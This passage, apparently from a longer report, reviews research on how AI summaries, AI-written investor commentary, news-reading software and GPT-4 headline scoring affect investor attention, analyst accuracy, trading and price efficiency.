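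Summaries may track share prices better than full documents because they remove differences in sentiment scores that come only from padding. Suppose two companies publish the same ten sentences of bad news, but one adds 90 neutral sentences and the other adds 40. A program that averages sentiment over all sentences would score the documents −0.10 and −0.20, although the news is identical. Summaries that kept only the ten bad sentences would both score −1. The more extreme scores are not themselves evidence that summaries track prices better, since multiplying every score by five would also make the scores more extreme without explaining share prices any better.

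The authors withdrew the paper on 9 October 2025. One of them had tried to replicate its key results independently, using the approach the paper described, and the analyses "did not yield results supporting the reported findings". The authors did not say what had gone wrong in the original work. The paper is no longer evidence that summaries carry extra signal, though its withdrawal doesn't prove that they carry none.

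The same three authors also withdrew *Financial Statement Analysis with Large Language Models* (2024) from the same public repository in February 2025, without giving a reason there. The paper reported that GPT-4 predicted the direction of companies' future earnings better than human analysts. A related policy brief, *Large Language Models and the Future of Financial Analysis*, is temporarily offline for revision at the author's request. No failed replication is known in either case, and authors sometimes withdraw drafts for harmless reasons, but it would be unwise to rely on either work until a new version appears.

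Without *Bloated Disclosures*, there is no good reason to think that investors learn *more* from a summary than from a careful reading of the original, and a professional who was going to read the whole filing anyway should probably still do so. The remaining claim is weaker, that AI summaries are mostly faithful and give readers much of a document's content in far less time. That can still help investors, as it did the shareholder in the earlier example, who came out ahead with a summary that kept only half of the benefit.

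### What readers take in

Tony Cho, Allen Huang, Joseph Pacelli and Kristina Rennekamp conducted the closest study of AI summaries in financial news. They used the "Key Points" boxes that the *Wall Street Journal* began testing at the top of its articles (AI News, *The WSJ Tests AI-Generated Summaries to Enhance Reader Experience*). Their sample has 1,734 articles about 158 companies from July 2024 to June 2025, and about a third had an AI summary (LeCompte, *Effects of AI-generated Financial News Summaries*). Articles with summaries produced higher trading volume and stronger market reactions (Ethier 2026, *New Harvard Business School Research Takes Aim At Some Of AI’s Biggest*).

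The extra trading is somewhat surprising because the *Journal*'s summaries accompanied articles that its subscribers could already read, whereas AP's stories introduced small companies to people who had never read about them. The companies in the sample averaged 11 articles each, so they were hardly obscure. If the summaries did cause the extra trading, they probably did so by changing what readers noticed and how they understood it. Cho and colleagues take this view and call the summaries "interpretive cues".

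But the *Journal* may have added summaries mainly to stories that would have moved prices more anyway, which might explain part of the difference. A stronger reaction is an improvement if investors would otherwise have responded too little to the news, but a distortion if the price later falls back, as it did in Chen's dissertation after social media bots spread companies' tweets.

Cho and colleagues avoided the selection problem with a controlled experiment that randomly assigned graduate business students articles with or without an AI summary. The results suggested that summaries improved comprehension and recall of the full article, despite the common fear that people will read the summary and skim the rest. Summaries also drew readers' attention to the highlighted points. This is the best evidence that people absorb the information in a summary, though students in an experiment probably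 read more carefully than people checking the news on their phones.

Wong and colleagues tested AI summaries on real investors in China, where most listed companies hold an online meeting after publishing their annual report and anyone who attends can type in questions for management. In April and May 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 1,105 companies on the same meeting platform to have a visible summary or none. For 762 companies, an icon on the meeting page opened an AI-generated summary of the annual report in five bullet points. For half of these, the summary also labelled each point as positive, negative or neutral. The other 343 companies had no visible summary. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should have differed only by chance before the meetings.

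Companies with summaries received 19.86 questions on average, against 14.27 for the others, a raw difference of 39 percent. The headline estimate is 46 percent, presumably after statistical adjustment. The summaries did not clearly bring more people to the meetings, so the extra questions came mainly from people who would have attended anyway. Investors opened each summary, a short list of bullet points, only 23 times on average, or about once for every ten participants. There was roughly one extra question for every four openings, which is a large response.

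The summaries also influenced what investors asked. In meetings where investors could see a summary, 57 percent of questions matched its topics, compared with 50 percent for companies whose summaries the researchers generated but did not show. Combined with the question totals, these figures imply that about four of the nearly six extra questions per company concerned topics in the summary. Investors who had asked nothing the year before were the most likely to follow the summary, while experienced investors moved towards topics it left out. Investors picked up negative points more often than positive ones.

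Managers gave longer answers with more numbers and supporting evidence, and trading in these companies' shares rose. These results show that summaries affect attention and willingness to take part, which is not quite the same as understanding. The least experienced investors relied most on the five points, so they also had the most to lose if the model chose the wrong ones.

Chatbots may inflate people's confidence in their own ability more than static summaries do. In *Interactivity and Illusions of Ability*, Croom (2025) had participants answer questions about two companies' earnings releases. One group typed questions into a fictional tool called FinGPT and watched the replies appear one word at a time. A second group saw the same questions and replies on a fixed page, and a third had no tool. Croom then asked participants how well they thought they could do such tasks without help. The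 chat group rated their ability higher than either of the other groups did, but scored worse on a quiz than the fixed-page group.

Croom attributes the effect to conversation blurring the line between the user's ability and the tool's, so that people credit themselves with some of the work. In a further experiment, everyone asked questions and only the tool's interactivity varied, and the effect remained. In the last of the three experiments, it appeared on a complex task but not on a simpler one, and people who rated themselves more highly were more willing to invest. Investors mostly ask chatbots for interpretation, often on complex matters, so they may come away more confident and less well informed than if they had read the same answer as an article.

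### Whether better information leads to better decisions

Investors do not always trade on the relevant facts they are shown. Blankespoor, deHaan and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Individual Investors Disregard Earnings News?*, studied individuals who saw automated articles that reported both a company's latest earnings and its past share returns. These investors traded in response to the past returns, and there was no evidence that they took the earnings into account. The articles had made the earnings figure very easy to find, so presumably the remaining difficulty was understanding what it meant. A language model could help by explaining why the earnings matter more, but it could also draw attention to past returns by listing the 12-month share price gain first.

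Much of the evidence on decisions concerns professional analysts, whose forecasts researchers can compare with the results that companies later report. Italy's data protection authority objected to how OpenAI collected personal data, and ChatGPT was unavailable there from 31 March to 28 April 2023, according to *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans* (2024). This created a natural experiment. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same companies and still had access. Both groups were forecasting the same earnings, so a change at a company should have affected them equally.

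During the ban, text detectors found less AI use by the Italian analysts, who also issued fewer forecasts than the foreign analysts. The effect was stronger among analysts with a technical background and those whose earlier reports looked more AI-assisted, which supports the idea that losing ChatGPT caused it. Forecasts became less accurate and relied more on industry-wide information, and bid-ask spreads widened. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, an earlier version of the work, found that spreads widened most for companies with few institutional investors and little analyst coverage, where investors have the fewest alternatives to ChatGPT.

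Investors in Italy also reacted more strongly to earnings announcements during the ban, but in Cho and colleagues' data, articles with AI summaries drew stronger reactions. Both findings can be right, because analysts who use AI before an announcement can make the results less surprising, while a summary published with the news can make more people respond to it.

The ban lasted only four weeks and came four months after ChatGPT's release, so it is surprising that it affected market-wide spreads at all. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) reports that the output of software developers in Italy fell by around half in the first two business days and then recovered, probably because they got round the ban or found substitutes. If analysts did the same, the estimates understate what a complete loss of AI would have done. The estimates are also a better guide to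 the effects of suddenly losing AI than to its long-run effects, since people who lose a tool they have just built into their work may do worse for a while than if they had never had it.

Access to more AI made some analysts in the United States less accurate. In December 2023 the financial data provider FactSet introduced Mercury, an AI platform that let subscribers question FactSet's databases in plain English and produce charts automatically at no extra cost. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2026) compared brokerage analysts' reports that cited FactSet with reports that relied on other providers, before and after Mercury's introduction. The data cover 46,853 report-company pairs from January 2022 to October 2024.

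After Mercury arrived, reports that cited FactSet drew on 26 percent more distinct sources, covered 24 percent more topics and used 21 percent more analytical methods than expected from the comparison. They were also more likely to come out within three days of an earnings announcement. But their forecasts became less accurate on average relative to others, and the reports set off less trading above normal levels. The loss of accuracy was concentrated among analysts with complex portfolios, small teams or forecasts for several companies to revise on the same day, and was weak or absent among other analysts.

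Xue and colleagues attribute this to limited attention. The richer reports contained more conflicting signals, and an overloaded analyst may not have had time to reconcile them. To check whether the information had become worse, the researchers trained a random forest, a program that averages the predictions of many decision trees, on the same signals from the reports along with company data and recent forecasts. Its accuracy didn't fall after Mercury, even where human accuracy did, so the information needed for a good forecast was still there. The analysts faced the same problem as the shareholder in the earlier example, with the effort moving from finding material to judging it.

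The study's main limitation is that the researchers could see which reports cited FactSet, but not who used Mercury. Some of the comparison reports may have involved ChatGPT or similar tools, which would make the estimated effects too small. The share of reports citing FactSet also rose from about 25 percent to nearly 50 percent, with a disproportionate part of the increase coming from small brokerages, so the group of analysts behind those reports changed somewhat. The results held when the researchers reweighted the reports to make the groups comparable. Similar tests on Bloomberg and two other data providers showed no change, which makes an industry-wide trend an unlikely explanation. These checks don't rule out every difference between the analysts.

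The Italian and American results seem to conflict because losing AI reduced accuracy in one case and gaining it reduced accuracy in the other. Xue and colleagues point out that the tools do different jobs. People mostly use general chatbots to shorten or simplify material they already have, whereas Mercury gave analysts additional material. A tool that cuts 200 pages to five points demands less of a reader's attention, while one that adds a dozen charts to a report demands more, so the two shouldn't be expected to have the same effect just because both run on a language model.

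There is less evidence on trading itself. Aghbabali, Chung and Huh rated companies by how well an AI system could turn their filings into useful explanations for a non-expert. After ChatGPT's release, informed trading and trading costs fell at highly rated companies, according to UB School of Management's *When AI reads the fine print, markets begin to shift*, an account that AI wrote and university staff edited. This fits the dealer example, in which the spread narrows when fewer traders know more than others. But in the Chinese data, heavier chatbot use went with wider spreads, probably because people ask most about a company when its prospects are unclear. The researchers who used that data say they can't tell whether AI made anyone a better investor.

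Some large investors seem to profit from using generative AI. *Generative AI and Asset Management* reports that hedge funds that adopted it outperformed, and attributes this to staff with AI skills and to ChatGPT's strength in analysing information about individual companies. Smaller, younger and less active hedge funds earned no significant return from adopting it, and neither did other kinds of fund. A similar divide may be forming among retail investors. In Blankespoor, Croom and Grant's survey, those with more financial education used AI for harder tasks, such as calculations and company comparisons, and on a wider range of documents.

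## AI-written commentary on investor platforms

Much of what investors read online is one person's opinion, such as that a share is cheap or that everybody should buy it before Friday. Language models now write some of this commentary too. Readers who doubt an AI summary can compare it with the source document, but these opinions have no such document to check.

A company filing can confirm that Inventure lost 13 cents a share, but the claim that Inventure is a bargain at $9 is an opinion. Even if later events support it, the writer may have been lucky rather than good at analysis. Researchers therefore judge commentary in bulk, by what happened to share prices after thousands of posts.

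Studies of investor platforms try to separate articles that help forecast returns from articles that only increase trading. For example, a share might trade at $10 when a bullish article appears. If the price rises to $10.20 over the next week and stays there, the article pointed to something the price did not yet reflect. If trading triples and the price jumps to $10.80 but is back at $10 two weeks later, the article did not help forecast returns, though it would have looked like the more important of the two on the first day. *Influence and Predictive Value of Seeking Alpha Articles* (2024) reports a similar split on Seeking Alpha, a site where investors publish share analysis. Accessible articles were more likely to set off heavy trading, and readers seemed to choose them by features visible without reading the text. Articles with the marks of detailed analysis gave better medium- and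 long-term advice but drew a weaker immediate response.

### Seeking Alpha and WallStreetBets

The most detailed evidence on AI commentary comes from Hirshleifer and colleagues, whose detection method the first section described. They collected text from Seeking Alpha and Reddit's WallStreetBets from June 2022 to December 2024, and estimated their main results on the two years after ChatGPT's release. That gave them 57,581 Seeking Alpha articles and 64,848 WallStreetBets posts and comments of more than 50 words, each mainly about one company. The two places have little in common:

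| | Seeking Alpha | WallStreetBets |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Over 60 editors check every article, usually within 10 to 24 hours | None before posting; moderators remove spam and abuse |
| Identity | Pseudonyms allowed, but the site knows the real name; one account each | Anonymous, with any number of accounts |
| Reward | A fee per article, plus payment for subscribers' views | Upvotes and standing in the forum |
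| Average length | 1,454 words | 114 words |
| Users | Average age 46, household income $321,000 | 72 percent under 29, nearly half earning under $50,000 |

Seeking Alpha's user figures come from its own publicity material, and the WallStreetBets figures come from a 2020 survey.

On Seeking Alpha, the average probability that an article was AI-written rose from almost nothing in November 2022 to 13.7 percent in late 2023. It then dropped to about 3 percent after the site told contributors to stop using AI. On WallStreetBets, the average rose more slowly and reached about 7 percent by the end of 2024.

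### When writers turned to AI

Seeking Alpha authors used AI more when they wrote about a company they had not covered in the past six months. The AI probability of those articles was 2.3 percentage points higher, a gap equal to 22 percent of the site's average. When Hirshleifer and colleagues compared each author's articles only with the same author's other articles, the gap shrank to about half a point, or 5 percent of the average. Most of the original gap therefore arose because authors who use AI a lot anyway were more likely to write about unfamiliar companies. A smaller part arose because individual authors used AI more when they wrote about such companies. AI use was also somewhat higher for companies with little news and few analysts. The researchers interpret these patterns as a sign that authors used AI to reduce the effort they spent on research.

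None of those patterns appeared on WallStreetBets, where AI use instead rose after heavy buying by retail investors. When a stock had been in the top tenth for net retail buying over the previous three days, the AI probability of posts about it was 1.6 to 2 points higher, a 44 to 55 percent increase over the average of 3.6. The increase was slightly larger when the researchers compared posts by the same user. They think people used AI to write persuasive posts about stocks that the forum was already excited about.

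Hirshleifer and colleagues cite a March 2024 post that urged readers to bet against Nike and compared the company's coming results to a "dumpster fire". GPTZero, the detector they used, put the probability that AI wrote it at 99.98 percent. In the abstract of the 2026 version of their paper, they add that AI-assisted posts leaned towards analysis and credibility on Seeking Alpha and towards emotion on WallStreetBets.

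### What the 35 basis points mean

Highly bullish AI articles on Seeking Alpha were followed by a gain of 35 basis points (0.35%, or $35 on $10,000) over the next week, with no reversal in the week after. This figure does not measure what an investor would earn by trading on the articles.

Hirshleifer and colleagues scored each article's tone by counting positive and negative words, and then fitted an equation of this form:

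abnormal return = a × AI + b × tone + c × (AI × tone) + other factors

AI runs from 0 (human) to 1 (machine), and tone counts standard deviations above or below the average. The estimates, in percentage points over five trading days, are a = −0.33, b = −0.15 and c = 0.35. The 35 basis points are c, the *difference* between how returns rise with tone after AI articles and how they rise with tone after human ones. Working the equation through gives these predictions, relative to a human article of average tone:

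| | Gloomier by one standard deviation | Average tone | More bullish by one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | +0.15 | 0 | −0.15 |
| AI-written | −0.53 | −0.33 | −0.13 |

An investor who bought after bullish AI articles would have done about 0.4 points better than one who bought after gloomy AI articles, but no better than one who bought after an average human article. (The −0.33 is the least certain of the three estimates, so the lower level of the AI row may be due to chance.) The data suggest that the tone of AI articles ranked stocks in the right order, while the tone of human articles ranked them in slightly the wrong order. Earlier research had found human articles on the site informative, but the new result fits later work in which social media signals became less useful after 2021, when a retail buying frenzy drove up the shares of the video game retailer GameStop.

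Two other findings are consistent with this. On days with an AI article on Seeking Alpha, small investors' purchases better predicted the next week's returns. One standard deviation more net buying was associated with an extra 0.43 percentage points of return, compared with 0.05 on days with a human article. Bid-ask spreads also narrowed over the next five days by about 5 percent of their average. At the average spread, this would reduce the cost of buying and later selling $10,000 of shares from about $41 to $39. Spreads narrowed half as much after human articles.

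The researchers also found about 10 percent less disagreement in the comments under AI articles, which they attribute to clearer information. But AI articles also drew 6 to 7 percent fewer comments, and articles with one comment or none appear to be counted as having no disagreement, so some of the difference may come from there being fewer comments.

The return result deserves the most caution. *Social Finance in the Age of AI* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a July 2025 version of the same work, found no power to predict future returns on either platform. It concluded that AI helped prices absorb existing information and did not generate new forecasts. The version released five months later presented return prediction as a headline finding. The later estimate may be better, since researchers often improve their methods between drafts. Still, it is only about twice its standard error,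 as is the estimate for small investors' purchases, and the study tests many relationships. The narrower spreads have far stronger statistical support and appear in both versions.

### Weaker articles, wider coverage

Mark Bradshaw and three co-authors studied about 76,000 Seeking Alpha articles and reached a less favorable view of individual AI articles. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The AI Content Problem*, they found that AI use peaked at 13.5 percent, almost the same as Hirshleifer's figure. Comparing trading in the ten minutes before and after publication, they found that volume rose 15.6 percent around human articles and 8 percent around AI ones. AI articles also moved prices less, drew fewer comments and were less often chosen as editors' picks.

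An article can get a weak first reaction and still contain a useful forecast. If readers pay little attention to it, the price adjusts later, and the article then seems to predict returns. *Influence and Predictive Value* describes much the same for detailed human articles. But the weak reaction to AI articles could equally mean that they contained little that was new, and readers noticed. The author's knowledge also seems to matter. AI-assisted articles by people with at least 18 months on the site got much stronger reactions than those by newcomers who joined in the months after ChatGPT came out.

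Bradshaw's team found the combined effect more favorable. Authors who adopted AI published 33 percent more articles than those who did not, and they began covering smaller companies that nobody had been covering. At the peak, contributors covered 47 percent of companies, up from about 40 percent. Liquidity rose by 5 to 6 percent and prices absorbed news faster, the Harvard Business School AI Institute reports. AP's automated stories had a similar effect for neglected companies, although an article that makes a recommendation differs from a template that repeats the results. *Financial analysis on social media and disclosure processing costs*, by Gomez, Heflin and colleagues, examined human-written analysis on the site and also found the greatest benefit where traditional coverage was thin. When the site carried more analysis before an earnings announcement, the gap between better- and less-informed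 investors was smaller when the results came out.

Seeking Alpha ended the boom in late 2023 by treating AI use as plagiarism, and the increase in AI users' output then reversed sharply. For a site that sells subscriptions, the rule makes sense if readers and editors both rate AI articles lower. It probably also left some small companies without any commentary.

A year later, Seeking Alpha began publishing machine-written reports of its own. Its *Combining the power of AI with human expertise to transform stock analysis* (2024) announced "Virtual Analyst Reports" on more than 3,000 US stocks, which combine contributors' analysis with the company's own ratings. The rule therefore limits who may publish AI commentary on the site more than how much of it subscribers see, and a detector run only on contributors' articles would miss the company's reports.

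### What followed AI posts on WallStreetBets

After AI posts on WallStreetBets, trading volume was 0.09 standard deviations higher and volatility 0.07 standard deviations higher for the next five days, though the evidence for volatility is weaker. Spreads did not narrow, and the tone of AI posts did not predict returns.

Volume and volatility also rise when a company publishes real news, so Hirshleifer and colleagues looked for "lottery events", days when a stock's return is its highest in 21 trading days and in the top tenth of the market. Past research links such jumps to speculative buying. The odds of a lottery event in the next five days were 44 percent higher after a day with an AI post. For rare events, odds are close to probabilities, so if the chance were 5 percent without a post (an invented figure), it would be about 7 percent with one.

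Comments under AI posts also echoed the post's tone more strongly. Each extra unit of positive tone in a post came with about 0.17 to 0.20 extra units in the comments for AI posts, compared with 0.07 to 0.08 for human posts. The researchers call this echoing sentiment contagion. On Seeking Alpha, the figure was about 0.22 whether a human or AI wrote the article. The two tone scores use different word lists, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little reason to think that WallStreetBets readers are more suggestible.

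The trading results may have a simpler explanation. AI posts tended to appear after small investors had bought heavily into a stock, and such a stock is likely to stay volatile whether or not anyone writes about it. The researchers adjusted for the past month's returns and volatility, recent news and the number of posts that day, but not for retail buying over the preceding days. The best evidence against this explanation is that human posts on the same forum showed no significant link with lottery events. But the estimate for human posts is still a 15 percent rise in the odds, and the data can't rule out that AI and human posts were equally good predictors. The researchers also didn't check whether prices fell back after the jumps, which would distinguish a bubble from good news.

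### Whether editors made the difference

Hirshleifer and colleagues conclude that the effect of AI depends on where people use it. They credit Seeking Alpha's editors, who can filter out poor work, and suggest that better-informed users, different incentives and each community's norms may also have contributed. Unlike an anonymous poster who wants upvotes, a paid author whose identity the site knows has a reputation to lose. These explanations are plausible, and they matter for policy because a platform can hire editors more easily than it can change its users.

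The study cannot separate the effect of editors from the effects of audience and pay, because it compares two platforms that differ in all three. Articles on one platform are also more than ten times as long as those on the other, and the typical stock covered has a market value of about $1.4 billion on Seeking Alpha and $3 billion on WallStreetBets. Isolating the effect of editorial review would require a single platform that introduced it in stages, as AP did with its automated stories.

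Parts of the contrast are also weak. Lottery events were about 29 percent less likely after AI articles on Seeking Alpha, but 31 percent less likely after human ones, so the lower likelihood seems to have little to do with AI. In the test of small investors' purchases, the estimate for WallStreetBets was about as large as the one for Seeking Alpha. It was not statistically significant because it was less precise, with only about 1,200 days on which a stock had an AI post on WallStreetBets, against some 3,900 on Seeking Alpha. Detection errors add to the uncertainty, since a detector that mistakes formulaic human writing for AI would partly be measuring style.

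During the months when AI articles supposedly worked well because Seeking Alpha's editors had screened them, the same editors were picking them less often as the best of the site, and the company later banned AI articles. Editors also miss things. The Wikipedia entry *Seeking Alpha* describes how stock promoters secretly paid writers to tout shares on the site years before ChatGPT. AI commentary seems to have been associated with better market conditions on the edited site and more speculation on the unedited one. It is reasonable to guess that editing caused the difference, but nobody has tested this yet.

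### The viral essays of February 2026

Two gloomy essays about the consequences of AI spread on X and LinkedIn in early 2026. One was by Matt Shumer, an AI commentator with a large following, and the other by Citrini Research, which publishes market analysis. Copyleaks' *AI-Assisted Essays are Shaking Markets* (2026) blames them for market falls and concludes that "anyone can now move markets". It estimates that AI may have generated 91.3 percent of Shumer's text and 25.8 percent of Citrini's.

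Copyleaks sells AI-detection software, so it benefits if people worry about undisclosed AI text. Its post gives no share prices, publication times or account of what else happened on those days, so its claim of a market effect is unsupported. Even with good data, an event study would be hard to do because viral essays gather readers over days, and there is no single moment when the news came out. Causation may also run the other way, because falling share prices make people more inclined to share a gloomy essay.

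Copyleaks measures the share of a text's wording that looks machine-written, so its percentages are limited evidence of AI's role in the argument. An author who worked out an argument alone and had a model write it up would score close to 100, while one who took the whole argument from a chatbot and retyped it in their own words would score close to zero. If the 25.8 percent figure is right, people wrote about three-quarters of the Citrini essay, which makes it an odd example of AI moving a market.

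It also doesn't follow that anyone can use AI to write an essay that spreads. Copyleaks itself calls Shumer an influencer, and it picked two essays that spread while ignoring the fluent AI-assisted essays that drew little attention. Easier drafting may well let more people try, but the resulting increase in essays would be little evidence of any one essay's chance of spreading.

The essays still complicate the idea that editors make AI commentary safe. Both came from named sources with reputations at stake, as on Seeking Alpha, but appeared on networks where no editor has to approve a post, as on WallStreetBets. Because they were forecasts about a whole economy, an editor could have corrected their facts but not judged whether their conclusions were right. If the essays did cause shares to fall, investors may have been pricing in a risk they had neglected, or reacting to each other's alarm.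 A recovery within weeks with no change in the outlook would suggest alarm, though there was so much AI news in 2026 that the outlook rarely stayed the same for that long.

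## Faster prices and more informative prices

A market is usually called efficient if its prices reflect the available information. The first section separated how soon public news enters the price from how much of it eventually does. This definition also covers how much the price reveals that nobody has published yet.

Suppose a snack maker's shares trade at $10, and results due tomorrow will show that they are worth $9. Today a fund counts the lorries leaving the company's warehouse, concludes that sales are weak and sells, which pushes the price to $9.70. When the results come out, trading programs push the price to $9.20 within five seconds, and slower investors bring it to $9 over the next two days. The market responded to the published results quickly and fully, but only the first 30-cent fall gave outsiders information that was not yet public. If more funds had counted lorries, the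 price might have been $9.10 before the release and barely moved after it. A large price move after earnings can therefore be a sign that the earlier price contained little information about them.

Prices can adjust faster without becoming much more informative. From 2007 to June 2013, a small group of traders paid to receive the University of Michigan's consumer sentiment index two seconds before everyone else. Prices adjusted in less than 200 milliseconds, but this early access brought the information into prices only about two seconds sooner.

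### How a program trades on a headline

News analytics software gives traders a similar head start on company news. Von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa (2015), in *First to “Read” the News*, describe how RavenPack, a major vendor, processed stories from Dow Jones Newswires. Take an invented story that a drinks company has completed its purchase of a snack maker, with a bank as its adviser:

1. The software finds every company that the story names.
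2. It tries to identify the type of event and each company's part in it. The drinks company gets the label "acquisition – completed – acquirer". Many stories fit no known type.
3. It gives each company a relevance score from 0 to 100. The buyer gets 100 and the bank gets about 20, because advising on one deal has little effect on a bank's value.
4. It scores sentiment from 0 to 100, with 50 as neutral.
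5. It sends the scores to clients about 300 milliseconds after the newswire published the story.
6. A client's program ignores the bank, since RavenPack recommends dropping anything below 90 for relevance. It buys the drinks company's shares if the sentiment is far enough above 50.

Scores like these were useful well before language models. In *When machines read the news*, Groß-Klußmann and Hautsch (2011) tracked shares on the London Stock Exchange at 20-second intervals. They found that returns, volatility, trading volume and spreads all responded to news, but they needed the relevance score to filter out noise. Sentiment helped predict the direction of later price movements, although wider spreads reduced the profit from trading on it.

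A correlation like this doesn't show that the software had an effect, because the news itself moves prices. Von Beschwitz and colleagues avoided this problem by using RavenPack's mistakes. The company launched its fast service in April 2009, and later versions were better at matching articles to companies. RavenPack also ran the newer software on old articles, so the researchers could see which relevant articles the version on sale at the time had missed. The missed articles were about as important as the ones it had caught, but clients' programs received no signal to trade on them.

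The data cover 321,912 pairs of articles and companies up to September 2012. When RavenPack had picked up an article, the share of the two-minute price response that came in the first five seconds was 1.3 percentage points higher, an increase of about a tenth over the average share. The researchers found no such difference in articles from before April 2009, when nobody could have traded on the scores.

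Trading also became more expensive in those five seconds. The dealer from the first section would expect this, because some customers already know the news and the dealer may not.

RavenPack also made the opposite mistake, marking some articles as highly relevant when they were not. Prices at first moved almost as they did for relevant news. They began to reverse after about 30 seconds, roughly the time a fast human trader needs to read and react, and most of the move was gone after two minutes. The reversal is clear in the researchers' graphs, but the statistical estimate is imprecise because there were few such articles. In the published version, von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa (2020) call these distortions small and quickly corrected. They also found the software had its greatest effect on press releases, because it was good at filtering out companies' positive spin. The social media bots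 in Chen's dissertation, by contrast, passed such spin on.

RavenPack was only one vendor, so the total effect of news-reading programs was probably much larger than these estimates. Even so, the benefit was that prices adjusted a few seconds sooner, which matters a lot to whoever trades in those seconds but very little to a company raising money or a retiree who owns the shares.

### What a language model gets from a headline

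Language models made the scoring step much simpler. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) gave GPT-4 only a company's name and a headline, and told it to act as a financial expert and judge whether the headline was good or bad for the company's share price in the short term. The model answered YES, NO or UNKNOWN with a one-sentence reason, and the researchers converted the answers to 1, −1 or 0.

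In December 2023, a headline reported that the insurer Cigna had called off its pursuit of rival Humana and planned a big share buyback. A data vendor's tool gave Humana a favourable sentiment score of 0.65. GPT-4 classified the news as unfavourable for Humana, because its shareholders might lose the premium a buyer would have paid.

The October 2025 version of the paper covers 159,137 headline observations on 4,123 US companies from October 2021 to May 2024. The model's training data ended in September 2021, so it could not have included the share price moves that followed the headlines. The researchers kept only stories that were mainly about the company and did not repeat a similar event from the previous 90 days.

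Each day they formed a hypothetical portfolio that bought companies with good headlines and sold short those with bad ones, meaning it sold borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. They measured the first reaction to overnight news from the previous day's close to the next opening price, and the portfolio gained on 93.3 percent of days. For news during trading hours, measured from the previous close to 15 minutes after the release, it gained on 88.8 percent.

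Nobody could have earned these gains, because they are measured from before the news was out. They show how well the model's reading of a headline matched the market's reaction. A program that is right about only 60 percent of headlines would come out ahead on about 93 percent of days if each day had 51 independent headlines followed by price moves of equal size, so the gains don't show that GPT-4 was right about 93 percent of headlines.

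The portfolio earned an average of 0.34 percent a day from overnight news between the market's open and close, before trading costs. About three-quarters of this came from short sales after bad news. The portfolio earned another 0.19 percent the next day and no reliable return after that, so prices took about two days to reflect the headlines. The strategy still made money when buying and selling cost a total of 0.10 percent, but not 0.20 percent.

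The later gains were concentrated in smaller companies. A good headline, compared with a neutral one, was associated with an extra 0.49 percent for small companies and 0.09 percent for the rest. They also depended on the type of news:

| Type of news | First reaction in the direction of GPT-4's answer | Later drift in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings and revenue | 3.37 percent | None |
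| Clinical trials | 3.09 percent | None |
| Strategic partnerships | 0.93 percent | None |
| Healthcare conference presentations | 1.04 percent | 0.34 percent |
| Share dealings by company insiders | 0.71 percent | 0.26 percent |
| Dividends | 0.46 percent | 0.22 percent |

"None" means that the drift was too small to distinguish from zero. The market priced earnings news almost immediately, which is consistent with the finding that AP's automated earnings stories, which arrived hours later, did not change the speed of price discovery. Some of the types of news that the market priced more slowly take more work to interpret. For example, an insider may sell shares because the company is in trouble or because of a divorce.

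Lopez-Lira and Tang also report that the strategy became less profitable. Its annualised Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by its variability, fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. Their theoretical model predicts such a decline, because once many investors act on the same reading of a headline, the first price already reflects it and there is no drift left to exploit.

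They call this evidence suggestive and accept that changing market conditions may have contributed. The dates are another reason for caution. More than half of the fall came between late 2021 and 2022, but ChatGPT launched only in November 2022, and the version of GPT-4 in the test dates from March 2023. A Sharpe ratio estimated from a single quarter of daily returns also has a standard error of about 2. The later fall, from 2.33 to 1.22, fits the timing of the technology's spread better, but it could easily be chance.

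In *Can News Predict the Market?*, however, Karaoglu and Gowda (2026) used 480 cases from 20 US companies to test language models that had no special training. The models did no better than simple baselines at predicting short-term price movements and were particularly poor at predicting falls. This result may be compatible with Lopez-Lira and Tang's. Karaoglu and Gowda's main system used models much smaller than GPT-4, and Lopez-Lira and Tang found that accuracy generally rose with model size. Karaoglu and Gowda also predicted one company's share price at a time, which makes a small advantage much harder to detect than averaging over many companies does.

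### When news is already in the price

Most people read about an event after its price move is over. *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News* (Kargarzadeh, Khaledian and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 4.57 million articles on about 3,000 US stocks from 2023 to 2026. A small classifier, trained on labels from one of OpenAI's models, sorted the articles into 17 types. The researchers grouped similar articles and found that 55 percent were follow-up coverage of an existing story.

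They then added up each stock's abnormal returns in the direction of the news, starting five days before publication. On average, the total reached 0.58 percent by the close on publication day and fell back to 0.20 percent 20 trading days later. For earnings news, the total on publication day was only 1.06 times the total 20 days later, so nearly all of the move lasted. Rumours had a similar pattern. Prices moved 0.36 percent on the day of the rumour, fell back by 0.09 percent before the next ordinary report on the subject, and moved 0.01 percent on the day of that report.

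Some of this apparent foresight arises because journalists write about price moves that have already happened. Over the five days up to and including publication, shares had moved 1.07 percent in the direction of articles on retail-analysis sites. Shares had not moved in the direction of the news before stories on press wires, which carry companies' own releases. When the researchers counted only the first report of each story, the early move for earnings news fell from 1.41 to 1.02 percent.

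The researchers measured price changes after publication by comparing stocks in the news with stocks of similar size that had received neutral coverage. They conclude that markets "underreact to numbers and overreact to stories". Between 6 and 20 trading days after publication, prices drifted a further 0.22 percent in the direction of earnings news. Prices reversed by 0.18 percent after product launches and by 0.34 percent after stories that linked a stock to the wider economy.

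The earnings result is consistent with Lopez-Lira and Tang's finding of no drift after earnings headlines, because 0.22 percent over 15 trading days is about 0.015 percent a day, far too little for their test to detect. Several of the researchers who reported the earnings result work for firms that sell news data or trading systems, though their main finding, that little of the move remains after publication, does little to promote those products. Their sentiment labels come from articles that may describe price moves, so they say the results describe timing and do not prove that articles move prices.

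### Why prices cannot reveal everything

So far the news has been something that somebody had already published. Prices reveal more than that only if people pay to find things out. The third section gave the reason why prices can't fully reflect company filings, and the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz made the general argument in 1980. Simonian (2026), in *The Algorithmic Market Hypothesis*, sets it out, and it works as follows:

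1. Finding something out costs money. Counting the snack maker's lorries costs a fund, say, $50,000.
2. The fund pays only if it expects to recover the $50,000 by trading on what it learns.
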